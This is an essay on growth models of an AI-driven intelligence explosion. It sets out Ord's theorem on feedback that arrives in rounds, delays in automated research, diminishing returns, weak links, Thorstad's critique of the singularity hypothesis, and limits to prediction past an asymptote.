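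Squaring the logarithmic factor brings the asymptote back. Multiplying A·log A by log(log A) instead gives a triple exponential, which still has no asymptote. Each further nested logarithm adds another layer of exponentials, but raising the last factor to any power above one produces an asymptote.

All these laws fit into a very narrow gap between exponential growth and a finite-time singularity. A·log A eventually exceeds A by any margin, but it eventually falls behind A^1.01, which reaches infinity in finite time. If ideas get even slightly harder to find than the other factors allow for, so that the law becomes A^0.99·log A, the growth rate eventually falls and long-run growth is slower than exponential. Ord concedes that the gap is narrow and that duplicated work or the exhaustion of easy ideas could push growth out of it. If Kurzweil's law were the only route to acceleration without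 an asymptote, the middle view would be little more than a mathematical curiosity.

### Feedback that comes in rounds

In a differential equation, every gain feeds back instantly, but real feedback takes time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl builds in steps of that length. AI systems also improve in steps, because someone has to design, train or install a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time.

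If the gains under the law with f(A) = A² arrive in rounds, each adding A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, so growth is doubly exponential. But if every round takes a month, A is finite in every month, because only finitely many rounds have finished and each has added a finite amount. This holds no matter how fast the gains increase. It also holds if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, since A then grows no faster than it would if every round took the minimum time.

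An asymptote therefore requires rounds whose lengths shrink toward zero. By Ord's theorem, when A grows in rounds, A has an asymptote if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

The proof needs no calculus. If the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time S, every round finishes by S. If the gains also add up to infinity, A passes every finite level by then. Both conditions are necessary. If the lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave A finite. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total, even after infinitely many rounds.

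Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n. The first has no asymptote because its rounds take infinitely long in total. The second has one because the slightly larger exponent brings the total time down to about 100.6 units.

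If both loops start at A = 1, each takes about 2.1 units of time to complete four rounds. By then the first loop has raised A past 10^619, and the second has raised it to 3.1. Halfway to its asymptote, after nearly 10^30 rounds, the second loop has added only about 69 to A. The theorem establishes whether an asymptote exists, but doesn't by itself show which process would be more dramatic to live through.

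A falling doubling time does not necessarily lead to an asymptote. Suppose each round of a loop takes one month, and the loop multiplies A by 2 in the first round, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and 256 in the fourth. The doubling time halves each month, from one month to a half, a quarter and an eighth. But the number of doublings per round rises from one to two, four and eight, so every round still takes a month. In Yudkowsky's series, the same halving leads to an asymptote because the rounds themselves get shorter.

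Ord's most practical example is a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure is about 310 times its starting level after a year and remains finite at every later date. This growth is super-exponential, so anyone who knew only the power-law model would wrongly expect an asymptote. Ord approximates the pattern with the smooth curve e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. At monthly rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the growth time (the reciprocal of the growth rate) is 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 months, so it falls more and more slowly. A hyperbola's growth time falls by a constant amount each month, so if it were 10 months in the first month and 5 in the second, it would be zero in the third.

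### What a fixed delay does to an AI software explosion

Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a model of automated research that doesn't use separate rounds. They start from the idea production function with AI systems doing all the work, and suppose that each software improvement takes a time D to deploy. The size of the research workforce then depends on the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding the next idea depends on the software of today:

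dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·(k·A(t−D))^λ

Here k is the research labour per unit of software quality. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay D above zero removes the asymptote, whatever the value of r. If D is three months, the workforce during the first three months depends only on software that existed at the start, so A can rise only by a finite amount. The workforce during the next three months then depends on software of finite quality, so A again rises by a finite amount, and the same holds for every later period.

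With r = 1.386 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which means that A is squared in that time. Before this pattern sets in, the delay slows growth considerably. Without the delay, their illustration has its asymptote at 16.65 months. With the delay, and with the workforce held at its starting size for the first three months, a numerical solution gives a 4.8-fold improvement after a year instead of a 26-fold one, and about a tenfold improvement at 16.65 months. The improvement reaches a thousandfold after about 33 months instead of 15.5.

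Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related speed limit. He defines R as the boost that a small gain in AI capability gives to later research, divided by the loss from research getting harder. If R is above 1, a small gain grows over successive development cycles. More money, computers or researchers make it grow faster, but its growth rate can't exceed ln R divided by the delay. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, a small lead can at most double every six months, however much research is done in between.

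The proof by Li and colleagues depends on where the delay enters, and it doesn't cover a system with a second channel through which improvements help immediately. For example, running an existing model more efficiently can enlarge the AI workforce without any new training. Installing the change still takes some time, so Ord's argument applies in principle. But a minimum of a few seconds per round would rule out an asymptote while barely limiting speed in practice.

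### How long real rounds take

AI research contains loops of very different lengths. Ord puts the loop at seconds for redesigning a model's scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and plan its work, and at months for improving the main training phase of a new model. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. He expects the shortest loops to run out of gains quickly. An AI system could rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but if the underlying model stayed the same, the improvements would probably soon stop.

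Training a new model is the obvious candidate for a lower limit, and so far this loop has been getting longer. Epoch AI examined 38 large language models and found that the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor investment, because a developer who starts later can use better algorithms and chips. On this trend, frontier runs would reach that length around 2027. But the trend is weak evidence about how short a run could be, because developers have chosen longer runs to put more computing into each model and could choose shorter ones if speed became more valuable.

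In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought works out how progress might keep accelerating even if each new model has to be trained from scratch. Suppose an algorithmic advance halves the computing needed to train a model of a given quality. Developers normally use the saving to train a better model, but they could instead train an equally good one in half the time. Forethought estimated, very roughly, that if retraining took no time, software efficiency would have to double five times for the pace of progress to double. With retraining, it would have to double six times, because one extra doubling goes into shortening the training runs. The excess exponent ε therefore falls from about 0.20 to about 0.17, so acceleration continues but takes about 20% longer.

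That estimate assumes developers have been shortening their runs all along. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which full automation arrives while a training run still takes 100 or 30 days and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The slowdown is much greater in that case.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to the asymptote without retraining | With an initial run of 30 days | With an initial run of 100 days |
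|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Every row still has an asymptote because the model lets training time fall towards zero. This satisfies Ord's condition, so Forethought and Ord don't disagree about the mathematics, but they differ on whether training time shortens gradually enough, and far enough, for a lower limit not to matter. Forethought expects real AI capabilities to reach some other limit before infinity, and warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't spread the work over enough chips.

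A lower limit on training time restrains the most explosive scenarios first and may hardly matter in gradual ones, because it takes effect sooner when each halving of the training run comes with less software progress. If a 100-day run can't be cut below an eighth of its length, or about 12 days, it can be halved only three times. In Forethought's central case, each halving comes with six doublings of software efficiency, so software improves about 260,000-fold before the limit takes effect. In Forethought's most aggressive case, each halving comes with only two doublings, so the limit takes effect after a 64-fold improvement.

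Shortening the final training run isn't enough, because the work that precedes it has to speed up too. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that before the run that produces a named model, companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this work could speed up, because better algorithms have historically made experiments as well as training runs more efficient. That history supports expecting substantially shorter experiments, but it can't show that an experiment whose result depends on watching a large model learn could shrink from weeks to minutes and then to seconds.

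Hardware loops look harder to shorten. AI could speed up chip design, but new factories take years to build. Burtsev notes that data centres also need power, cooling and networking, which expand at the pace of physical construction. A software explosion would have to wait for this construction only if it needed more computers than already exist.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks a lower limit on generation time is particularly likely, and describes how growth would then proceed. At first, human researchers do the work and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate set by machine speed. Finally, the improvements run out and capability levels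 off.

Suppose each round raises A by 10%, the first round takes 30 days, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. If this could go on forever, infinitely many rounds would fit into 300 days. If instead no round can take less than one day, the loop reaches that minimum after about 291 days, when A has risen only 23-fold, and A then grows by 10% a day. A is about 55 times its starting level on day 300, when the version without a minimum would reach its asymptote, and about 750,000 times by day 400.

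The machine-speed phase depends on each round raising A by a constant percentage. If each round added a constant amount instead, A would eventually rise linearly. If the percentage gains kept increasing, growth would stay super-exponential even with rounds of fixed length. Ord considers the constant percentage quite plausible but doesn't derive it, so his phases are best read as one reasonable path among several. Their order is also uncertain, because improvements could run out before the rounds reach their minimum length, in which case the machine-speed exponential would never occur.

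### Whether the missing asymptote matters

Defenders of the hyperbolic models can accept Ord's theorem and reply that it changes little, since almost nobody expects infinite capability. They need the equation to hold only over a limited range, as Sandberg argued, and growth over such a range can look much the same whether feedback comes in rounds or continuously. The continuous law dA/dt = A², starting from 1, reaches an asymptote at t = 1. If the feedback comes in rounds of 0.1 units, each adding 0.1·A², then A is only 6.1 at t = 1, but about 16,000 at t = 1.5 and 70 trillion at t = 1.7. People living through this would see the explosion come later, but would hardly care that the curve never becomes vertical.

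Growth without an asymptote can even be much faster than growth with one on any scale that could matter. A quantity A that grows at the rate A·(1 + ln A) has no asymptote, while one that grows at the rate A^1.1 has one at t = 10. If both start at the same value and t is in years, the first stays ahead until a minuscule fraction of a second before t = 10. By then both have passed 10^9,500, far beyond anything a physical quantity could reach.

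Burtsev makes the same point with simulations that rule out an asymptote by including a fixed six-month delay and a ceiling on capability. He marks two levels on his scale, one for broadly human-level AI and one for AI far beyond it. Without AI feeding back into AI research, the first level comes after 24 years and the second after 96. With the strongest feedback he tries, they come after 4.5 and 4.95 years, so the gap between them shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate the mechanism, not as forecasts, but the results show that an upheaval is still possible with both a delay and a ceiling.

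Sudden change doesn't require an asymptote in models of whole societies either. Sandberg describes one by Rein Taagepera that links population, technology and natural resources. Growth starts out hyperbolic. Once the population is large, it stops adding to the growth rate of technology, and if resources still last, population growth becomes doubly exponential. The model never reaches infinity, but it passes through crises in which one pattern of growth gives way to another, possibly within a very short time. Ord points out that AI research could become dangerous without any change in the shape of its growth curve. If AI merely made everything happen ten times as fast, society would have one year to adapt to a decade's worth of progress.

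The reply holds for danger and disruption, but it loses the fixed date that the argument for a singularity needs. A hyperbola must fail by a specific date, and Johansen and Sornette relied on such a date when they predicted a change of regime. A double exponential, or a loop with a minimum round length, has no such date. It must also fail eventually if resources are finite, but the timing depends on where the limits lie, which the growth law doesn't specify.

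## The case that diminishing returns prevent a singularity

Delays make the acceleration take longer but do not reverse it. A more sceptical view holds that each advance makes the next one harder, so progress levels off, or keeps its pace only because more and more people work on it. This is usually called diminishing returns, but the term covers several mechanisms. They produce quite different curves, and some still allow a vertical asymptote.

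### Limits on the size of science and on what there is to know

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated that the numbers of scientists and scientific papers had doubled every 10 to 15 years for about three centuries. The population had grown far more slowly, so the trend had to end. If one person in a thousand were a scientist and the population stayed constant, doubling every 15 years would make everyone a scientist within about 150 years. Price concluded that the exponential growth was the early part of a logistic curve, and that science was already nearing the slowdown.

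His ceiling applies to the people and money a society can spare for science, not to what those people can discover. It would be much weaker if machines did the research.

In the logistic model that Sandberg describes, knowledge itself has a ceiling because only so many useful facts exist. That rules out infinite progress no matter who does the research, but it still allows an upheaval. Sandberg calls the steep middle of the curve a historically very brief transition from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one. Knowledge takes about 220 years to climb from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths if it starts out growing at 2% a year, and 22 years if it starts out at 20%.

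The forecaster Theodore Modis placed the midpoint of the curve in the present. In a 2002 study, he gathered thirteen lists of milestones running from the big bang to modern times and treated the shrinking gaps between them as a sign of rising complexity. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve, preferred the logistic, and concluded that the pace of change was near its peak and would decline. Such forecasts are difficult because the early part of a logistic curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. When knowledge is at 1% of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 1% lower than at the start, say 1.98% a year instead of 2%. Modis's conclusion therefore depends on whose milestones one accepts and whether they already show a slowdown.

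### Discoveries that cost more and more

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher assumed no ceiling on discovery but argued that the number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of the total resources spent on science. Suppose the first such discovery requires total spending of 10 units, the second 100 and the third 1,000. A society that spends one unit a year waits 10 years for the first discovery, another 90 for the second and another 900 for the third. If its total spending instead grows tenfold every 50 years, it makes one first-rate discovery every 50 years, so exponential growth in resources produces only linear progress.

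The AI researcher François Chollet makes the same claim about modern science in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He cites an estimate that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, but judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He explains this with a simulated field of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each uses up to 100 units of effort on the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 units of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

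Chollet describes the decline as exponential, although these three figures fall by 61% and then by only 21%. He then applies an exponential decline to an AI that researches AI. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next one, but the impact of each discovery is smaller than the last by a constant factor. If the factor is two, impacts of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2. The AI's knowledge and speed therefore approach limits. Because its speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, its rate of progress falls toward zero.

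That conclusion is valid, and it agrees with Ord's theorem, since gains with a finite total can't produce an asymptote. But Chollet assumes that the total is finite. He says that he had no data for his distributions, and that progress would be proportional to effort if the supply of discoveries were unlimited. He also considers the objection that new paradigms open new fields, as the transistor did. He answers that paradigms come from a finite pool too, but this is the same assumption applied to paradigms instead of discoveries. His impression that AI had advanced slowly and linearly since the 1950s was easier to defend in 2012 than it is now.

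Rescher's law doesn't by itself exclude an asymptote either. It describes what happens when society supplies the resources. If discoveries themselves make research more productive, the outcome depends on whether productivity rises faster than the work each discovery requires. Suppose each major discovery makes the next one require ten times as much work but makes research twenty times as productive. Each discovery then takes half as long as the one before, and if the first takes ten years, the whole infinite series takes 20. If research becomes only five times as productive, each discovery takes twice as long as the one before.

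### Growth that depends on more researchers

The idea production function puts both halves into one equation. Jones (1995) proposed it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* because earlier growth models had a "scale effects" problem. They predicted that doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate of technology, but industrialised countries had greatly increased their research effort without growing faster.

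Dividing the idea production function by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ·E^λ·A^(−β)

Let the number of researchers E grow at a constant rate n. The factor E^λ then rises at the rate λn, while A^(−β) falls at the rate βg, because A itself grows at the rate g. The growth rate therefore changes in proportion to

(dg/dt)/g = λn − βg

If g is below λn/β, it rises, and if it is above, it falls. In the long run it settles at

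g = λn/β = r·n

This is ordinary exponential growth, and it lasts only as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. With r = 0.32, the older estimate for the United States economy, a research workforce growing by 4% a year sustains technological growth of 1.3% a year, and one growing by 1% sustains 0.3%.

If the number of researchers is fixed, n is zero and the growth rate drifts down toward zero. A never stops rising, however. With A starting at 1 and c standing for the constant δ·E^λ, the solution is

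A = (1 + β·c·t)^(1/β)

so A eventually grows as a power of time, t^(1/β), which is polynomial growth. Take λ = 1 and β = 3.1, which gives r = 0.32, and let technology start out growing at 2% a year. With a fixed number of researchers it would rise by a factor of 1.9 in a century, compared with 7.4 if growth had stayed at 2%.

Recent growth may be faster than the economy can sustain in the long run. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, finds that United States growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years because of rising education, better use of talent and capital, and a growing share of effort going into research. These sources eventually run out (the share of people working in research, for example, cannot exceed 100%), and growth at the technological frontier could then slow markedly.

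### How far research productivity has fallen

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of research productivity, which it defines as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, which converts salaries and equipment into a single unit. If research productivity were constant, a constant number of researchers would sustain steady exponential growth.

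Moore's law is the clearest case of diminishing returns in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of more than 18, or nearly 7% a year.

Bloom and colleagues measure technology across the United States economy by total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. Research effort rose about 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by nearly half. Productivity growth per unit of research effort therefore fell by a factor of about 41. At that pace it halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth constant. A review of further evidence, *Innovation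 gets (mostly) harder*, finds the same pattern in other fields.

The average could also have fallen because research has spread over more products. If an economy makes twice as many kinds of goods, it may need twice as many researchers to improve them all at the old rate, even if each is no harder to improve than before. Bloom and colleagues therefore also follow particular products and industries, such as chips, where researchers worked on the same goal throughout.

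Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, raises a second objection. It accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure but asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Over that period, the percentage gain per researcher fell 18-fold, but the number of transistors each researcher added to a chip rose about 165,000-fold.

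Both descriptions fit the same growth law, so the useful quantity is the exponent. For chips, research effort had to rise 18-fold to keep the growth rate steady while A rose three-million-fold. If λ = 1, then three million raised to the power β equals 18, so β ≈ 0.19 and r ≈ 5. For the economy as a whole, β is about 3.1 and r is about 0.32. Chips, the standard example of diminishing returns, therefore have returns far above the threshold of 1. Their growth still didn't become explosive, because transistors don't do the research and so E didn't rise in proportion to A.

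*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* accepts that the return on research has fallen but denies that the cause lies in ideas themselves. If the cause were the way people fund and organise research, for example, automated researchers might avoid it. Measurements of spending and growth can't settle the question, because they don't directly show why spending has outpaced growth.

### Weak links

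Progress can also stall because one necessary task fails to improve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Such tasks are complements, which means more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 for complements.

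Suppose σ = ½ and production consists of two equally important tasks, with levels Y1 and Y2. Output Y then satisfies 1/Y = 1/Y1 + 1/Y2. If both tasks are at level 2, output is 1. If the first task becomes infinitely productive, output rises only to 2, the level of the second.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the debate, notes that growth in their model can be modest even when automation is nearly complete. The model can also produce explosive growth if AI takes over every task in making both goods and ideas.

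Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The preferred value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would raise United States output by less than 1%, since software makes up about 2% of the economy. If cognitive work makes up a third of the economy, making it infinitely productive would raise output by a little under a fifth. These figures are low partly because the calculation leaves displaced workers idle, whereas in practice many would move to the tasks that remain scarce.

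What happens in the long run depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases:

- Some tasks always need people. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they set at 0.5% a year.
- Machines take over every task by some finite date. Growth explodes.
- The share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Growth may or may not explode.

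In the third case, the outcome depends on a number they call Φ, which measures the total strength of the feedback:

Φ = r·(θ_L + θ_K·s_K/(1 − s_K))

Here s_K is capital's share of income, and θ_L and θ_K measure how much a 1% increase in ideas improves people and machines, respectively, at their tasks. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti set r at one third, s_K at about 0.36 and θ_L at 0.5. When machines improve as they have across American private business, θ_K is 4.13 and Φ is 0.95. When all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

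In the private-business version, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three long-run cases are nearly identical for the first 75 years. In the computer-industry version, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Machines improve so fast in this version that temporary weak links only delay the explosion. In the private-business version, weak links that shrink without ever vanishing are enough to prevent an explosion, because Φ is below 1 and growth eventually settles at about 19% a year.

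But the value of 0.95 is too uncertain to place the economy safely below the threshold. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and rate how automated each one was in different years, a method they call heroic. Their approximation for Φ, which uses the speed of automation, gives about 1 with their central figures. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ to 1.3, and halving the speed of automation reduces it to about 0.6.

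Critics mostly dispute how fast automation is assumed to happen. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

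Weak links can also limit AI research itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI as doing a growing share of research tasks while people do the rest. With σ = ½, if people still have to do 10% of the tasks, research can go at most 100 times as fast as it would without AI, however many AI systems there are. At 1%, the limit is 10,000 times. A singularity in this model therefore requires two returns to exceed 1. One measures how quickly AI labour becomes more plentiful as research accumulates, and the other measures how quickly the limit set by human tasks rises. If the lower of the two is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If both are above 1, A becomes infinite in finite time, even though AI never takes over every task.

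### Thorstad's argument and Chalmers's defence

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, combines several of these mechanisms into a general case for scepticism. The hypothesis he attacks is that artificial agents will improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate, for long enough to cause a fundamental break in human history. Most defenders imagine machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A vertical asymptote is one way to get there, but the hypothesis doesn't require one. His argument runs as follows:

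1. The hypothesis posits very unusual growth, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find, whoever is looking for them.
3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth does not speed up, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast.
4. Finite resources and the laws of physics slow rapid growth.
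5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.
6. The main philosophical arguments for the hypothesis do not overcome these obstacles.
7. Substantial confidence in the hypothesis is therefore unjustified.

Chalmers had given one of those philosophical arguments in 2010. Its main steps are these:

1. People will build a machine that is more intelligent than they are, and therefore better at designing intelligent machines.
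2. Whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.
3. Unless something prevents it, each machine will use that ability to design a better successor.
4. Each generation therefore improves on the last by at least the same proportion, and after enough generations the machines far surpass humans.

If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence rises a thousandfold in 73 generations. This result depends on the percentage gain staying constant. If each gain is instead a tenth smaller than the last (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence never rises above about 2.65 times its starting level. If the gains eventually shrink more slowly, as in 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence has no upper limit, but it takes about six billion generations to rise tenfold. Showing that progress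 never stops therefore does not show that intelligence will rise much in a useful time.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy improvements had not yet been made, so it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms are sound, and they leave the thesis unsupported, though not refuted.

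Thorstad's other main target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) derives hyperbolic growth in intelligence. Bostrom calculates the rate of growth by dividing the effort put into designing a system by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Growth is hyperbolic only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and he defends this by supposing that roughly constant effort has doubled computer capacity every 18 months. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, citing the 18-fold increase in research effort on chips.

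This corrects the history but doesn't remove the asymptote. Bostrom's assumptions make growth proportional to the square of the level. With β ≈ 0.19 for chips, the power falls from 2 to about 1.8, still above one. To rule out an explosion, Thorstad also needs his fifth premise. He argues that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, yet hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. A survey he cites found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

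The chess and Go figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Both games use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points has ten times the odds against the same opponent. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad is right to demand a definition of intelligence under which a millionfold increase makes sense. But the models of automated research don't require one, because they depend only on how much each improvement in AI speeds up further research, which neither transistor counts nor game ratings measure.

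### Whether the supply of researchers can keep up

Defenders of the singularity can accept that ideas get harder to find and still argue that research effort may grow faster than the difficulty. Jones's rule for the growth rate, (dg/dt)/g = λn − βg, gives the condition for this to produce a singularity. With a fixed number of human researchers, the rule yields slow growth. But if AI systems do the research and their number rises in proportion to A, then n equals g, and A becomes infinite in finite time when λ is greater than β, as in the models of automated research.

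The model reaches an asymptote only if research effort grows in response to technology. If outside forces make research effort grow exponentially, even at 50% a year, technology also grows exponentially and never reaches an asymptote. If a 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by k%, the model has an asymptote when k·λ is greater than β, or equivalently k·r is greater than 1. With the economy-wide value of r = 0.32, k would have to be above 3.1. Kremer's model of population, in which each 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, falls just short of that. With the value of about 5 for chips, k would only have to be above 0.2.

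Feedback through investment can add to k. In Jones and Tonetti's work, r is only one third, yet growth can explode because better technology also improves machines, and the extra output pays for more of them. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation*, standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth when AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. Jones, whose equation expresses the sceptical case, also lists AI replacing human researchers among the forces that could offset a slowdown.

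Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He explains that research productivity measures what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research artificial agents will supply. He then argues that even a slow decline in productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. But the supply of research compounds over the same cycles, so the argument works only if the decline compounds faster, which his second premise alone cannot establish.

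The reply is weaker against other sceptical arguments. Extra researchers can't overcome a finite stock of discoveries, or an essential task that never improves. The reply also treats λ and β as constants. If β rises once the easier ideas have gone, returns can start above 1 and fall below it after a few more orders of magnitude of progress, which would turn an early explosion into ordinary growth. Past data can't rule this out, because they cover only the levels of technology already reached.

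The models differ mainly in what limits research and in whether that limit moves as technology improves:

| Model | Condition | Resulting curve |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Society can spare only so many people and so much money for science | Logistic growth in scientists and papers |
| Logistic model of knowledge, in Sandberg | A finite number of useful facts exists | Rises steeply, then levels off at a ceiling |
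| Rescher | Major discoveries grow with the logarithm of total spending, which grows exponentially | Linear |
| Chollet's self-improving AI | The impact of discoveries shrinks by a constant factor, with fixed resources | Levels off at a finite total |
| Jones, fixed number of researchers | β above 0 | Polynomial, as t^(1/β) |
| Jones, researchers growing at rate n | β above 0 | Exponential in the long run, at rate λn/β |
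| Idea production function, with effort proportional to A^k | k·λ greater than β | Finite-time singularity |
| Idea production function, with effort proportional to A^k | k·λ equal to β | Exponential |
| Idea production function, with effort proportional to A^k | k·λ less than β | Polynomial |
| Jones and Tonetti, permanent weak links | Some essential tasks always need people | Eventually exponential, at the slow rate at which people improve |
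| Jones and Tonetti, full automation | Machines take over every task by a finite date | Finite-time singularity |
| Jones and Tonetti, shrinking weak links | Φ above 1 | Finite-time singularity |
| Jones and Tonetti, shrinking weak links | Φ below 1 | Exponential in the long run, at rate Φ·n/(1 − Φ) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Returns on both AI labour and task coverage above 1 | Finite-time singularity |
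| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | The lower of the two returns below 1 | Slower than exponential |

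## The case that nothing can be predicted beyond the asymptote

Many people who expect a singularity also claim that nobody can foresee what comes after it. Vinge made this claim famous. In a January 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the change would be as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole.

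A prediction horizon is the date beyond which forecasts made from present knowledge stop being reliable. People defend the existence of such a horizon with at least four different arguments, which Vinge's comparison to a black hole makes easy to confuse. A black hole limits knowledge in two ways. Equations fail at the singularity at its centre, where, in the physicist Stephen Hawking's words as the Long Now Foundation quotes them, the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down". A black hole also has an event horizon, a surface that an observer outside cannot see past because no light gets out.

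### An equation with no value at the asymptote

The mathematical argument is the simplest:

1. Technology follows an equation whose solution becomes infinite at the date t*.
2. The solution has no value at t*, and the equation does not determine how to continue it.
3. The equation therefore gives no forecast for any later date.

The earlier hyperbola, A = 1/(1 − t), follows dA/dt = A² up to its asymptote at t = 1. Predicting the future from such an equation requires a starting value, and A has no value at t = 1. From then on, A = 0 satisfies the equation, as do A = 1/(3 − t), which restarts at 1/2, and A = 1/(1.5 − t), which restarts at 2 and blows up again at t = 1.5. Nothing that happened before t = 1 favours any of these solutions over the others.

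Substituting x = 1/A gives a unique continuation past the asymptote. The equation becomes dx/dt = −1, and x passes smoothly through zero at t = 1. The continuation is useless, however, because it again gives negative levels of technology, which are meaningless.

The same problem arises in Newton's theory of gravity. *Struggles with the Continuum* (2016) describes a 1992 proof by the mathematician Zhihong Xia that five or more point particles can shoot off to infinity in a finite time, after which the theory has no solution for them. *Determinism and Indeterminism* asks whether this is a prediction that particles can leave the universe or a sign that the theory is breaking down. For real stars, the theory is clearly breaking down, because stars have a size and can't travel faster than light.

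If some neglected process takes over from a growth equation before t*, as Ord suggests, forecasters need to identify that process, and doing so could tell them a great deal about what happens after t*. Suppose technology has a ceiling of 1,000, so that dA/dt = A²·(1 − A/1000). The curve stays close to the hyperbola for most of the climb, passes 990 at about t = 1.01 and remains just below 1,000 from then on, so knowing the ceiling is enough to make every later date forecastable again.

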